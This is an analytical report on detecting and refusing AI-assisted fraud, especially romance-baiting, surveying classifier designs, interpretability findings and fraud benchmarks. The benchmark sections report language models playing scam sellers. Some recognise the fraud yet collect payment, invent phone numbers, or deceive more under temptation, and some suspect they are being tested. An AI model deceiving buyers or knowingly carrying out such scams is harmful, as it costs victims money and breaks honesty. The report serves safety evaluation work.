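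Finding suitable conversations is also difficult. Victims' reports contain the messages fraudsters sent, but not their earlier requests to an AI model, which mostly only AI companies have. Honest romantic and financial conversations are private, so developers would need consent to use them. Another model can easily write artificial cases, but Ma and colleagues warn that synthetic scams often lack the context of real exchanges. As a reasonable compromise, developers could base artificial conversations on real fraud cases, then have people who know how such fraud works check a sample from every cell.

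### Recognising harm and refusing it

Filling the grid would take less work if a model already had a general idea of fraud that refusal training could use. Some researchers look for such ideas inside the model. As a model reads text, it represents each word, in context, as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents the difference. To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they add it to the model's internal numbers during another request, which is called steering.

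Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two such directions. At the last word of a user's request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the hidden formatting that follows the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the model classify a harmless request as one that could cause harm. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how it classified the request. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families and proposes training that links the two.

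The altered models in the AI Security Institute's tests also seem to show that a model can recognise a fraud and still not refuse it. One gave usable advice on inventing backstories for dating profiles, then told the user to be honest and not to create a fake persona.

Other studies examine whether different harms share the same representation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) looked at 55 kinds of harm and found that one dominant direction captured much of what they had in common. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the shared part from the part specific to each kind. If v is the direction for fraud and g is the general harm direction, scaled to length 1, the part specific to fraud is

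v − (v · g) g

The formula removes the part of v that points along g. Park and colleagues then added the remainder to the model's internal numbers while it processed harmless requests. For hate and adult content, this often made the model classify the requests as harmful, but for fraud it had little effect in any of the three small models they tested. Most of the signal that a fraud is harmful therefore appears to be in the shared part that the formula removes. This is encouraging because the shared part should also be available for a fraud with an unfamiliar story.

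However, their fraud examples were openly criminal, such as using a stolen identity to claim someone's tax refund. They also kept only pairs in which the model already refused the harmful request. The result therefore applies to frauds the model recognises and does not show that a friendly message would produce the same signal.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that different kinds of harm share a mechanism at a different point, when a model writes a harmful answer. They removed the 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) that contributed most to harmful answers. Removing parameters found with one kind of harm, such as malware, greatly reduced harmful answers about other kinds. The altered models could still recognise and explain harm, but they refused honest questions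 about personal finance more often, which would be a serious side effect for a fraud safeguard. Fraud was not among the five kinds of harm tested, and the method might do little against romance-baiting, where the text the model has to write is ordinary.

### Does refusal follow the general idea?

An optimistic reading of this work is that a model learns what fraud is during pretraining, from text such as court reports, victims' stories and novels about con men. Refusal training then has to attach a refusal to an existing idea, and examples from a few genres might be enough. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) supports the first part of this account. In the model OLMo-3, the representation of right and wrong had formed by the end of pretraining, and later training altered it only once. There is also some evidence that protection can spread to new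 kinds of harm. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a method for keeping models safe during further training also worked on privacy harms, which the researchers had left out of its reference model's training.

On a pessimistic reading, refusal stays tied to the topics and wording of its training examples, whatever else the model has learned. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusals mostly developed after pretraining. To see what drove them, he took 42 pairs of similar requests and copied parts of the model's moral representation between the two requests in each pair. Copying more of the representation changed the model's moral judgements more, but its refusals stopped changing once he had copied a single harm signal. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. Llama's refusals drew on a wider range of moral content,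 so this narrowness may depend on how a developer trains a model. If other models resemble OLMo-3, a model might represent deceiving a lonely person as wrong and still not refuse, because nothing in the request looks dangerous.

A model's general idea of harm may depend partly on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal numbers and found that they had mainly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words. In one set of tests, their accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% once the researchers controlled for those patterns. A detector's high score is therefore poor evidence that the model understands intent, though this doesn't refute the steering experiments, which changed the models' behaviour directly. Fraud may be especially hard to cover with a few examples. *HarmProfile* (2026) mapped harmful text from leading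 models by meaning and found that hate and privacy violations formed tight groups, while fraud was more scattered and partly overlapped with other harms.

The optimistic reading is better supported for openly stated fraud, where several methods find a signal that different harms share. The pessimistic reading is the safer assumption for the friendly messages of romance-baiting, because these experiments mostly used single instructions whose wording revealed the harm. A developer could get more direct evidence by measuring the harm signal in both versions of each trust-building case in the grid. If the signal is stronger in the deceptive version across all four genres, the model is detecting the fraud and training can concentrate on making it refuse. If the signal is the same in both versions, the model has not connected the message to the earlier lie, and rewarding more refusals could make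 it refuse affectionate messages whether or not they are deceptive.

The developer could also train the model on three genres and test whether its refusals improve on the fourth. If they do, the developer would not need to add a row to the grid for every new story that fraud groups invent.

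## Training a separate classifier and using it on unfamiliar frauds

A developer can run the same experiment, a held-out genre test, on a separate classifier by training it on some genres and testing it on one left out of training. Most research on fraud detection changes something else between training and testing, such as the source of the messages or the scam campaign. It also mostly concerns a different task from the one an AI company faces.

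### Protecting a target and detecting an offender

People use "fraud detection" for two tasks. One protects a target by judging a message they have received, as a phone app or an email filter does. The other detects an offender by judging what a user asks an AI model to do.

The two tasks use different evidence. A detector on the target's phone has the finished message, often with a link or phone number to check, but not what the sender knows. A detector inside an AI service may have the sender's notes on an invented suitor, which the target never sees, or only one sentence and a request to translate it. The same text can also need different labels, because someone who pastes a fake police notice into a chatbot may be a recipient checking whether it is real.

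Frauds are also much rarer among requests to an AI model than among messages that people submit for checking. Suppose a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest cases. If half of the submitted messages are scams, about 95% of its flags are correct. If one request in 2,000 to a model is fraudulent, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The same detector could therefore be useful for advising worried recipients but too unreliable for deciding which users a model should refuse.

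### What each design needs when the story changes

The oldest design is a small classifier trained on labelled scams. Developers collect messages, label each one as a scam or honest, and adjust the model until its labels match theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy behind the labels from what the unsafe examples have in common, because it is never given the policy itself. This exposes it to the same shortcut learning as refusal training. When a new kind of fraud appears, developers have to gather examples, label them and train the classifier again.

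A separate classifier works well on familiar fraud if it is trained on enough examples. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, built a collection of 185,300 cases from the Korean police, of which about 39,000 are phone conversations or text messages. Their small models, trained on this collection, beat the average performance of GPT-4o and Gemini by 10% on nine tasks, including recognising scam conversations. The researchers keep the real scam conversations private to prevent fraudsters from reusing them, so developers elsewhere need their own.

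A second design asks a large general-purpose model to judge each message. The model has already learned about many kinds of fraud, so it may not need new examples to recognise a new kind. But its accuracy can depend heavily on the instruction. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues asked nine models to label messages as scam, clean or uncertain. The small Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 2.6% of the clean messages as clean when given a plain instruction, but 41.9% when given a list of 12 common signs of a scam. The same list made OpenAI's o1, the best model under the plain instruction, slightly less accurate. One of the signs was romantic interest, which could lead a model to suspect honest couples.

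The third design classifies content against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input each time it classifies something, so a developer can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI found this especially useful when a harm is changing quickly or examples are scarce, and both are true of a new type of fraud. A policy that defines fraud by its elements might cover the new type without any edits.

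Reasoning about a policy is flexible, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes a lot of time and computing. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model an accuracy of 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version. These scores understate accuracy on each policy, because the models had to apply several policies at once and a mistake on any of them made the whole answer wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, 93% accuracy on each would give 48% overall. The report has no separate figure for fraud.

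Developers can also use a policy to generate training examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company writes a "constitution" listing harmful and harmless kinds of content, uses it to generate many artificial requests and answers in varied language and styles, and trains classifiers on them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes the researchers as saying that they can adapt quickly to new threats by updating the constitution. A developer could therefore cover a new type of fraud before many victims had reported it, although the artificial examples might miss what is new about the real ones.

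Anthropic's classifiers mainly targeted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a dangerous answer usually contains technical detail. An affectionate message contains none, so good results on weapons are weak evidence that the classifiers would catch romance-baiting. The later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is better suited to romance-baiting because it judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier system examined outputs in isolation. A low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to computing.

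| Design | Where the rule comes from | What a new genre requires |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on labelled scams | Patterns in the examples | New labelled examples and retraining |
| Large model with a prompt | General knowledge and a short instruction | Possibly nothing, but the prompt needs testing again |
| Model that reads a policy | The policy text | An edit if the policy lists genres, possibly nothing if it defines fraud by its elements |
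| Classifier trained on examples generated from a policy | Artificial examples | New artificial examples and retraining |

### From a test set to a company's data

Topcuoglu and colleagues compared the first two designs on unfamiliar messages. They trained BERT, a compact language model from 2018, on 1,200 messages split equally among scams, clean messages and uncertain ones that experts could not classify without more information. BERT scored 0.59 on 300 other messages from the same collection, but 0.393 on 59,991 messages held by a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, given a prompt but no extra training, scored 0.610 on the researchers' full collection of 2,742 messages and 0.596 on the company's.

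These scores are micro F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Micro F1 adds up the results for all the labels before applying the F1 formula. When every message gets exactly one label, each mistake counts once as a false alarm for the label the classifier chose and once as a miss for the correct one. Precision and recall are then equal, and micro F1 is the share of messages labeled correctly. BERT labeled 59% of the test messages correctly and 39.3% of the company's.

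A program that always answered "scam" would have scored 0.518 on the company's messages, because 51.8% of them were scams. BERT scored lower than that, and Llama scored only about eight points higher. Llama's steady score is good evidence that a large model's judgement holds up when the data changes, but that judgement was too inaccurate for a developer to rely on.

The two models' starting scores are also not directly comparable, because BERT was tested on 300 messages with equal numbers of each label, while Llama was tested on 2,742 with unequal numbers. BERT had few examples to learn from, and it scored as low as 0.36 under other training settings. Both models are old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

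Most importantly, the researchers changed the source of the messages without isolating the effect of genre. They collected their own messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers. The company's messages may have covered different genres, but they may also have differed in format, or in how readily people called a message uncertain. BERT's worse performance on the company's messages therefore shows that a small classifier can fail outside its own collection, but not that unfamiliar stories caused the failure. To test this, the researchers would have to separate the company's scams into genres that BERT had met in training and genres that it had not.

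### The hardest genre depends on the test

Results for separate genres might seem to identify the stories that classifiers find difficult. The evidence does not agree on which they are.

*Scam Shield*, the detector that missed more than a quarter of romance scams, has four small classifiers vote on each message. If they disagree, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on scams decides. In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models instead. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 8,564 fraud messages in English and Chinese, based on 146 real cases, and gave them to 15 models. Each model acted first as an assistant advising a user and then as a character who had received the message personally. Each time a model asked for more details, it received another message, first a more credible one, then a more urgent one, then a more emotional one. A model's score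 is the share of frauds it recognised and rejected.

| Detector | Romance or online relationship | Job offer | Weakest type in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scam Shield*'s voting system | 73% | 84% | Romance, 73% |
| o1, asked to label messages | 93% | 95% | Online shops, 73% |
| GPT-4o as an assistant | 97% | 77% | Phishing, 74% |
| GPT-4o playing a character | 72% | 1% | Job offers, 1% |

The o1 figures are from Topcuoglu and colleagues, and the romance figure rests on only 15 cases. Their job scam sample is larger, and o1 recognised 178 of the 188 scams in it. Yet fake job postings were the hardest type for 14 of the 15 models in the character version of Yang and colleagues' test. When the same models acted as assistants, six did worse on phishing than on job postings.

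The messages were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain GPT-4o's fall from 77% to 1%. A model playing a job seeker may accept an offer to stay in role. The 1% result should seriously concern anyone who lets an AI agent apply for jobs, but it is weak evidence that job scams are hard to recognise.

The romance results differ for another reason. *Scam Shield* attributes its misses to messages that manipulate emotions without clearly mentioning money, while Yang and colleagues removed cases with ambiguous fraudulent intent. In one of their examples, an affectionate sender asks for part of a social security number and bank account details. That message tells a romantic story but belongs to extraction, or close to it. Their 97% therefore gives little reason to expect good results on weeks of friendly conversation.

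*Scam Shield*'s results by genre also evidently leave out honest messages, so no false alarm was possible. Its F1 for romance, 0.844, is what the formula gives for its recall of 0.731 if precision is 100%, and the same is true of the other five types. The results therefore don't measure how many sincere love letters the system would flag.

Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested recognised fewer frauds in Chinese than in English. Fraudsters who change language as well as story could therefore escape a classifier that reliably detects the new story in English.

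### A new campaign is easier than a new genre

Some detectors are almost perfect on frauds that were not in their training data. King, Ozen and colleagues (2025), in *PP3D*, built a browser tool that uses a screenshot of a web page and the text in it to detect six types of manipulative page, including false virus warnings, fake prize draws and fake technical support. They collected 74 campaigns, each a set of similar pages on different websites, and held out ten of them from training, one at a time. The tool caught at least 99% of the pages in each held-out campaign, with a false positive rate of 1%.

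This test is easier than recognising a new type of fraud because other campaigns of the same type stayed in training. The collection had at least three campaigns of every type, and 29 for fake software downloads. When the researchers removed one download campaign, the tool could still learn from 28 others that used similar buttons, warnings and promises. A page of this kind also has to make its demand at once, so all the evidence is on the screen. For the Poipet portfolio, a similar test would be recognising a new fake betting platform after training on dozens of others. Recognising a romance scam after training only on betting platforms would be much harder.

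A second test shows that this kind of knowledge remains useful on later frauds. Several months later, King and colleagues collected 137 pages from ten new campaigns, and the tool caught 97.8% of them, missing three. Two of the missed pages had unconventional designs. The researchers expect the tool to fail when a page's appearance or wording is very different from anything in training, so they recommend regularly collecting new pages and retraining it. Its false alarms had the same cause as its misses. For example, it flagged a real cosmetics shop because the shop's prize wheel looked like a fake lottery.

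Paudel and Stringhini (2025), in *LOKI*, came closer to testing on a held-out genre. Their system predicts which search engine queries will lead to scam websites. They trained it on four of five scam categories (shopping, cryptocurrency, adult content and gambling, pharmacies, and pets) and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each category in turn. They then used a separate detector to measure the share of scams among the websites returned by the system's chosen queries. When cryptocurrency was left out of training, the share was 20%, twice that of the best simple rule for choosing queries. The system also beat the best simple rule for adult content and gambling, pharmacies, and pets, and equalled it for shopping.

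This is encouraging evidence that a trained model can learn something that several kinds of scam share. Even as a test of websites, it has two limits. The researchers used a tenth of the missing category's data to choose the best version of the model, so the category was not completely new. They also compared the system with simple rules rather than with the same system trained on all five categories, so the results don't show how much leaving out a category reduced performance. For example, if recall on an unfamiliar category were 70%, training on that category might raise it to 95%, or only to 72%.

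The queries are also very different from a fraudster's messages. People type them when looking for something to buy, and none of the five categories was romance.

### Do any language cues carry over?

A classifier would handle new genres more easily if all fraudsters wrote alike in some respect. Paudel and Stringhini tested this for individual words. For each category, they found the 20 terms most associated with scam websites, such as "cheap", "free" and "sale" for shopping, and used them to choose queries in the other categories. Some terms worked less well outside their own category. For pharmacies, terms from adult content and gambling produced 14% scam websites, compared with 23% for pharmacy terms. Cryptocurrency terms worked as well for gambling as gambling terms did. Five of the 20 pairings of one category with another showed no loss.

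The words that carried over probably did so because the scams made similar promises. Cryptocurrency and gambling sites, for example, both offer quick money. Investment terms are likely to help less in detecting romance-baiting, at least until the fraudster mentions profits. The trained system did better than the simple rules on most of the categories left out of its training, which suggests that combinations of words are more useful signs of fraud than any fixed list.

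Persuasive tactics are a more general candidate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FraudShield*, had three experienced professionals sort the methods common to many frauds into four groups:

- pressure to act quickly
- suspicious information, such as a doubtful link or offer
- requests for sensitive data
- claims meant to establish credibility

Their system prompts a language model to find phrases that suggest each tactic and to rate its confidence in each match. It discards the low-confidence matches, marks the rest in the text, and gives a model the marked text and the reasons for the marks. On the frauds that Yang and colleagues created, the system improved four models' scores by an average of 23.88% when they acted as assistants and 47.17% when they played characters. Ordinary safety reminders did not help, and some made the models worse at recognising fraud.

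The gains across five types of fraud suggest that attention to tactics helps with more than one story. But Xu and colleagues drew their four groups of tactics partly from published descriptions of the same set of frauds, so none of the types tested was new to the system's design. The tactics also fit some stages of a fraud better than others. A single message demanding payment of a fake police fine can show all four. A month of affectionate conversation may include no deadline, doubtful link or request for data, and the fraudster builds credibility by describing an ordinary life in detail.

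Honest messages, such as real police notices, use these tactics too, so there is no good evidence here for a set of words that marks deception in every genre. Frauds in different genres more reliably share a relation between facts, such as a payment that buys nothing or a biography that contradicts an earlier one. However well a classifier has learned the language of fraud, it can detect that relation only if it has both facts.

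### Using a detector on the fraudster's side

Results from tests on messages that targets receive are still of some use to an AI company, because a model's draft is often the message that the target will receive, and the company can run a detector on it. A demand for a fee to release winnings looks much the same before it is sent and after it arrives. The tests are therefore indirect evidence about detecting offenders at the extraction stage. They are much weaker evidence about the friendly stages, and they do not cover material that targets never receive, such as a manager's instructions to staff.

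A detector that reads only the draft would also flag a con man's dialogue in a novel and a bank's fraud-training email. It must also be given the request and the earlier conversation, which is why the change in Anthropic's later system matters for detecting fraud. The detector should therefore be trained on whole exchanges between users and an AI model. The 24-cell grid for refusal training could supply these exchanges, and a written policy could help generate more.

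Isak and Dressman found that pooling a user's sessions catches more misuse. Of the published results, this bears most directly on offenders, although they did not test romance fraud. The policy-based classifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic can also classify users' requests, and they are the most promising designs for a new genre because the definition of fraud need not mention a story. Neither company's published figures for these classifiers measure how well they detect a new genre of fraud, so a developer would have to run the held-out genre test before relying on one.

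The developer should test the fast first stage separately. OpenAI and Anthropic often screen content with a fast classifier and send only part of it to a slower one. The system's recall is then the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the cases it receives. If the first stage forwards 60% of the frauds in a new genre and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 57%, and even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 60%.

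The small classifier may therefore be the weak point, because it depends most on familiar examples. Sending a small random sample of unflagged conversations to the stronger classifier would help reveal what the small one misses. It would also expose some honest users' conversations to a further check, so the sample should be no larger than the developer needs to notice a new story.

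## Testing whether refusals follow the intent or the story

A held-out genre test leaves one type of fraud out of refusal training, then checks whether the model refuses it. This lets a developer test a safeguard on an unfamiliar fraud without guessing what fraud groups will invent next. However, if the developer leaves out romance scams, a large model's pretraining data will still have included descriptions of them. The test therefore shows whether refusals extend to a story already covered in pretraining. Extending them to a story that nobody has written about yet could be harder.

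### Setting up the test

Fraud groups blend genres, so removing one from training takes some care. Romance-baiting, for example, is both a romance and an investment fraud. If the developer holds out investment fraud but keeps romance-baiting in training, the safeguard will already have learned from fake trading profits. The developer therefore has to remove every case that includes the held-out genre, even if it also belongs to another. In their test on scam websites, Paudel and Stringhini put cryptocurrency, finance and investment in one category, so these related stories were held out together. But they also grouped dating services with gambling, and a developer testing the Poipet portfolio would need to separate the two.

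The developer then writes matched pairs in every genre, including those used in training. Each pair needs an earlier fact that settles whether anyone is being deceived. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, even experts were unsure about 802 of the 2,742 messages. A pair built from messages like these would have no right answer. Different people should write the training cases and the test cases, or the safeguard may do well on the test by learning one writer's habits.

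The test should run whole conversations. Adnan and colleagues' system detected 126 scams on the target's side, 94 of them only through the part that read the conversation. On the offender's side, a test conversation might start with an invented biography, continue through friendly translations and end with talk of money. The developer should record the request at which the model first declines, because a model that refuses only at the last step has already helped with the others. Answers vary between runs, so the developer should run each conversation several times.

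Some runs should put the model under pressure. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, gave nine models neutral and tempting versions of the same tasks. Every model deceived more under temptation, and some that had looked honest in the neutral version became less honest than others. In a fraud test, the pressure could come from a manager who wants results by the end of the shift.

The developer next scores what happens to the target. If the model talks to a simulated target, the developer records whether the target pays. If the model only drafts or translates, the developer records whether the user receives text that supports the lie. A model fails if it objects to fraud but still supplies the message. It can pass without refusing by offering only a truthful version. For the honest half of each pair, the developer records whether the user got the help they asked for. *ScamWorld*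 (2026), which sends AI agents to reconstructed scam websites, similarly includes legitimate sites. Every model completed nearly all the legitimate tasks, so a general failure to act doesn't explain why a model avoided the scams.

Finally, the developer compares results on the seen genres with results on the unseen one, and repeats the test leaving out each genre in turn. The seen and unseen genres need a similar mix of cases. In *ScamWorld*, for example, English websites deceived agents more often than those in other languages, but a third of the English sites were investment scams, compared with 8% of those in other European languages. Within one family of scams, deception rates were similar across languages.

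### Two measures and an invented result

Two measures summarise the comparison:

fall in recall = recall in seen genres − recall in the held-out genre

matched-pair gap = share of deceptive versions declined − share of honest versions declined

An answer counts as "declined" if it withholds the deceptive help, even if it offers a truthful alternative. A safeguard that tracks intent perfectly has no fall in recall and a gap of 100 percentage points in every genre, while one that reacts only to the story has a gap of zero.

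Suppose a developer trains a model on romance, investment and gambling scams but not on police-fine scams, then tests it on 30 pairs from the three genres used in training and 30 pairs from the police-fine genre.

| What the model does with a pair | Seen genres | Held-out genre |
|---|---|---|
| Declines only the deceptive version | 25 | 10 |
| Declines both | 2 | 8 |
| Helps with both | 3 | 11 |
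| Declines only the honest version | 0 | 1 |

The model catches 27 of 30 frauds in the seen genres and 18 of 30 in the unseen one, so recall falls from 90% to 60%. The matched-pair gap falls further, from 83 points to 30. In eight of the 18 pairs where the model catches the fraud in the unseen genre, it also refuses the honest user, so those eight catches are poor evidence that it detected deception.

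Thirty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 74–97% for 27 of 30 and about 42–75% for 18 of 30. Although these ranges just overlap, a related calculation for the difference puts the fall between about 8 and 49 percentage points. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that recall is lower in the unseen genre, but can't tell whether the problem is minor or severe.

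With 300 cases in each group and the same percentages, the intervals narrow to 86–93% and 54–65%, and the interval for the fall is about 23 to 36 points. Smaller falls require larger samples to detect. If the model had caught 24 of the 30 unseen frauds, the fall would have been 10 points, which the developer could not distinguish from no fall with 30 cases per group. The developer would need about 200 per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. These calculations assume independent cases, so 200 rewordings of ten situations would provide much less evidence than 200 different situations.

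Recall may have fallen because police-fine scams are harder to recognise than romance scams, and testing more cases cannot show whether that is the reason. To check, the developer can train another version on all four genres and run it on the same 30 police cases. If that version catches 28, leaving the genre out of training probably caused most of the fall. If it catches only 19, these scams are hard to recognise even with training, and collecting more examples of the same kind may not help much.

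### Ten models in a marketplace scam

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) scores the target's money directly, although it does not hold out a genre for testing. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, tested ten current models on a common advance-fee fraud, in which a seller offers a free item online, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. She told each model to play the seller and get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The instructions used no trick to get round safeguards and never called the exchange a scam.

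The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters. All four wanted the item and were willing to pay for delivery, but they needed different amounts of reassurance. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money, while the guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found again. Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, for a total of 1,200.

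Of these, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, typically by the third turn. The models differed greatly, as these results for 120 conversations each show:

| Seller model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Recognised the scam and took payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
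| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | Reasoning hidden |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 | 65 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave seven refusals or warnings and GLM 5.3 gave none, so a test that counted only these would make Opus look barely safer. Yet buyers paid GLM four times as often. Opus usually stayed in the conversation and agreed that the buyer would pay only when the furniture arrived, which removes the fraud because the buyer risks nothing. It did this in 88 conversations, and in 44 of them it openly declined the instructions and offered to play an honest seller instead.

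GPT and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to payment on delivery mostly because the buyer resisted, rather than out of their own caution. GPT did so 29 times, always with the guarded buyer, and the other three buyers paid it in advance every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed every time with the guarded buyer but only 11 times in 90 with the other three. Scoring what happens to the target's money therefore corrects the refusal count, but it can also make a model look safer than it is when the target is stubborn. A developer should record refusals, warnings and honest alternatives separately and report them for each kind of target.

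The guarded buyer also prompted the clearest lies. Squire had not given the sellers a phone number, so any number they offered was invented. Kimi gave this buyer a number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all of them. DeepSeek did so in eight, and the buyer again paid every time. In one of those eight, DeepSeek described the number in its private reasoning as "fabricated but consistent".

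### Recognising a scam and continuing anyway

Squire also searched the sellers' messages and readable reasoning for signs that they had recognised a possible scam, and found them in 472 conversations. The seller refused or warned the buyer in 194 of these, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money anyway in 133. The remaining nine ended without payment in some other way. When the seller neither refused nor warned the buyer, buyers paid in 48% of the conversations where it had recognised the scam, compared with 85% where its reasoning showed no sign of this. Recognition was therefore associated with much safer behaviour, but was far from enough to ensure it.

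Among the sellers that continued, Sonnet reasoned in one conversation that it did intend to deliver, and Opus reasoned in another that paying half up front would protect the buyer. Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes treated the exchange as permitted role-play. Squire concludes that the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk. This is a useful suggestion for training, because a model has no basis for promising that the furniture will be delivered, but it can tell that a stranger is about to pay for something they haven't seen.

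Treating all 737 payments as knowing fraud is a problem because the sellers' instructions, which Squire published, do not include any statement that the furniture is missing or that nobody will deliver it. The instructions discourage collection in person and push for advance payment, which are strong warning signs, but they also describe the area where the seller delivers. Sonnet had no basis for believing it would deliver, but nothing in its instructions contradicted that belief. The best evidence of deceptive intent, as defined here, comes from the sellers that recognised a probable scam or invented an identity to get paid. The other payments show that a model will follow a suspicious sales script, which is a worrying but separate problem.

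A matched pair would resolve this. One seller's instructions could state that a van is booked for Thursday, and the other's that there is no furniture. If Opus declined advance payment in both cases, its caution would be a sensible policy towards strangers' money, but not evidence that it tracks intent. Grok's perfect record needs the same check, because Squire's experiment has no honest seller whom Grok could wrongly refuse.

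Using the same model as seller and buyer also makes the payment rate hard to interpret, because a lower rate could mean a more honest seller or a more suspicious buyer. Squire plans to use one fixed buyer in future. In one conversation, Muse's seller warned Muse's buyer not to pay. The buyer mistook the warning for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model's instructions, and ignored it. The seller then returned to its pitch and the buyer paid. A person would probably have reacted differently to a plain warning.

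Squire also found signs that the seller suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly with Opus and Kimi. In nine of the Opus conversations, the clue was an obviously artificial payment address. The models that suspected a test were mostly those that declined to run the scam, so their suspicion may have made the results look slightly safer than they should.

The experiment covers one fraud, at one price, in English, with the models set to low reasoning effort. Payment comes within a few turns, so there is almost no trust-building. The experiment is good evidence that current models can differ widely on the same fraud, but it doesn't show whether any of them would treat romance-baiting the same way.

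### Why the UK tests seem more reassuring

The UK AI Security Institute found that models gave fraudsters little usable help, with 88.5% of answers generic at best. Most of Squire's conversations, however, ended in payment. Both results can be true because they measure different kinds of help.

Mai and colleagues measured useful information, without simulating a victim. They looked for ready-made material and for knowledge beyond an ordinary web search, and found that 67.5% of answers were no better than basic search results. Squire measured conversational labour, in which the model answers the buyer's questions, handles doubts and gives payment details. A short message telling a buyer where to send a delivery fee would score near the bottom for information because anyone could write it, even though the fraudster uses it to collect the money.

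Fraud groups already know what to write, but somebody has to write it to every target, so a model can replace a worker even if it teaches the criminals nothing. Running both sides of Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, and under half a cent per payment with four of the models. These figures exclude the costs of marketplace accounts and moving the money, but they suggest that trafficked labour may not remain cheaper than automation, at least for quick frauds.

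The studies also used different models and different frauds, so comparing their percentages cannot show whether safeguards got worse between them. Someone would have to run the same models through both tests to find out. For a developer worried about romance-baiting, the labour result matters more, because the workers mostly ask for polishing, translation and replies.

### How a test can mislead

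Tests of deception often leave out necessary facts. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DeceptionBench*, built scenarios to measure how readily models deceive in different areas of life. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked that benchmark and found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive. They also found corrupted prompts. The benchmark had a reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, but agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct if the judges and the grader are both guessing at a missing fact.

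Fraud tests can have the same fault. One of the two scams that Adnan and colleagues' system missed was a romance-baiting chat that never reached an investment, a payment, a link or a request for secrecy. The researchers' reason for calling it a scam was not in the chat, so a safeguard reading only the chat could not use it. A developer who scored this as a failure would be training the safeguard to suspect friendliness. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) takes a better approach. Its fictional companies deal with customers under real written rules, so anyone can check what a customer is owed and whether the model's claim is false. A fraud test could similarly give the model a record showing that the account is empty or that the police case does not exist.

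Publishing a scenario can also make later tests less reliable. Squire's seller, furniture and payment details are now public, and Squire warns that models trained on them may recognise the benchmark rather than the scam. Scores would then improve without making buyers any safer. A developer should keep some cases private and compare results on the public and private cases. A model that declines the public furniture scam but carries out a private version with a free piano has probably memorised the test.

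A grader that searches for apologies will credit a model with refusing even if it apologises and then writes the message. It may also count refusals that have nothing to do with fraud. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, the commercial service running GPT-5 rejected nearly 4% of some 175,000 scam messages as inappropriate, for reasons such as profanity. A filter that rejects a message for profanity hasn't detected the scam, and it would reject an honest message containing the same words.

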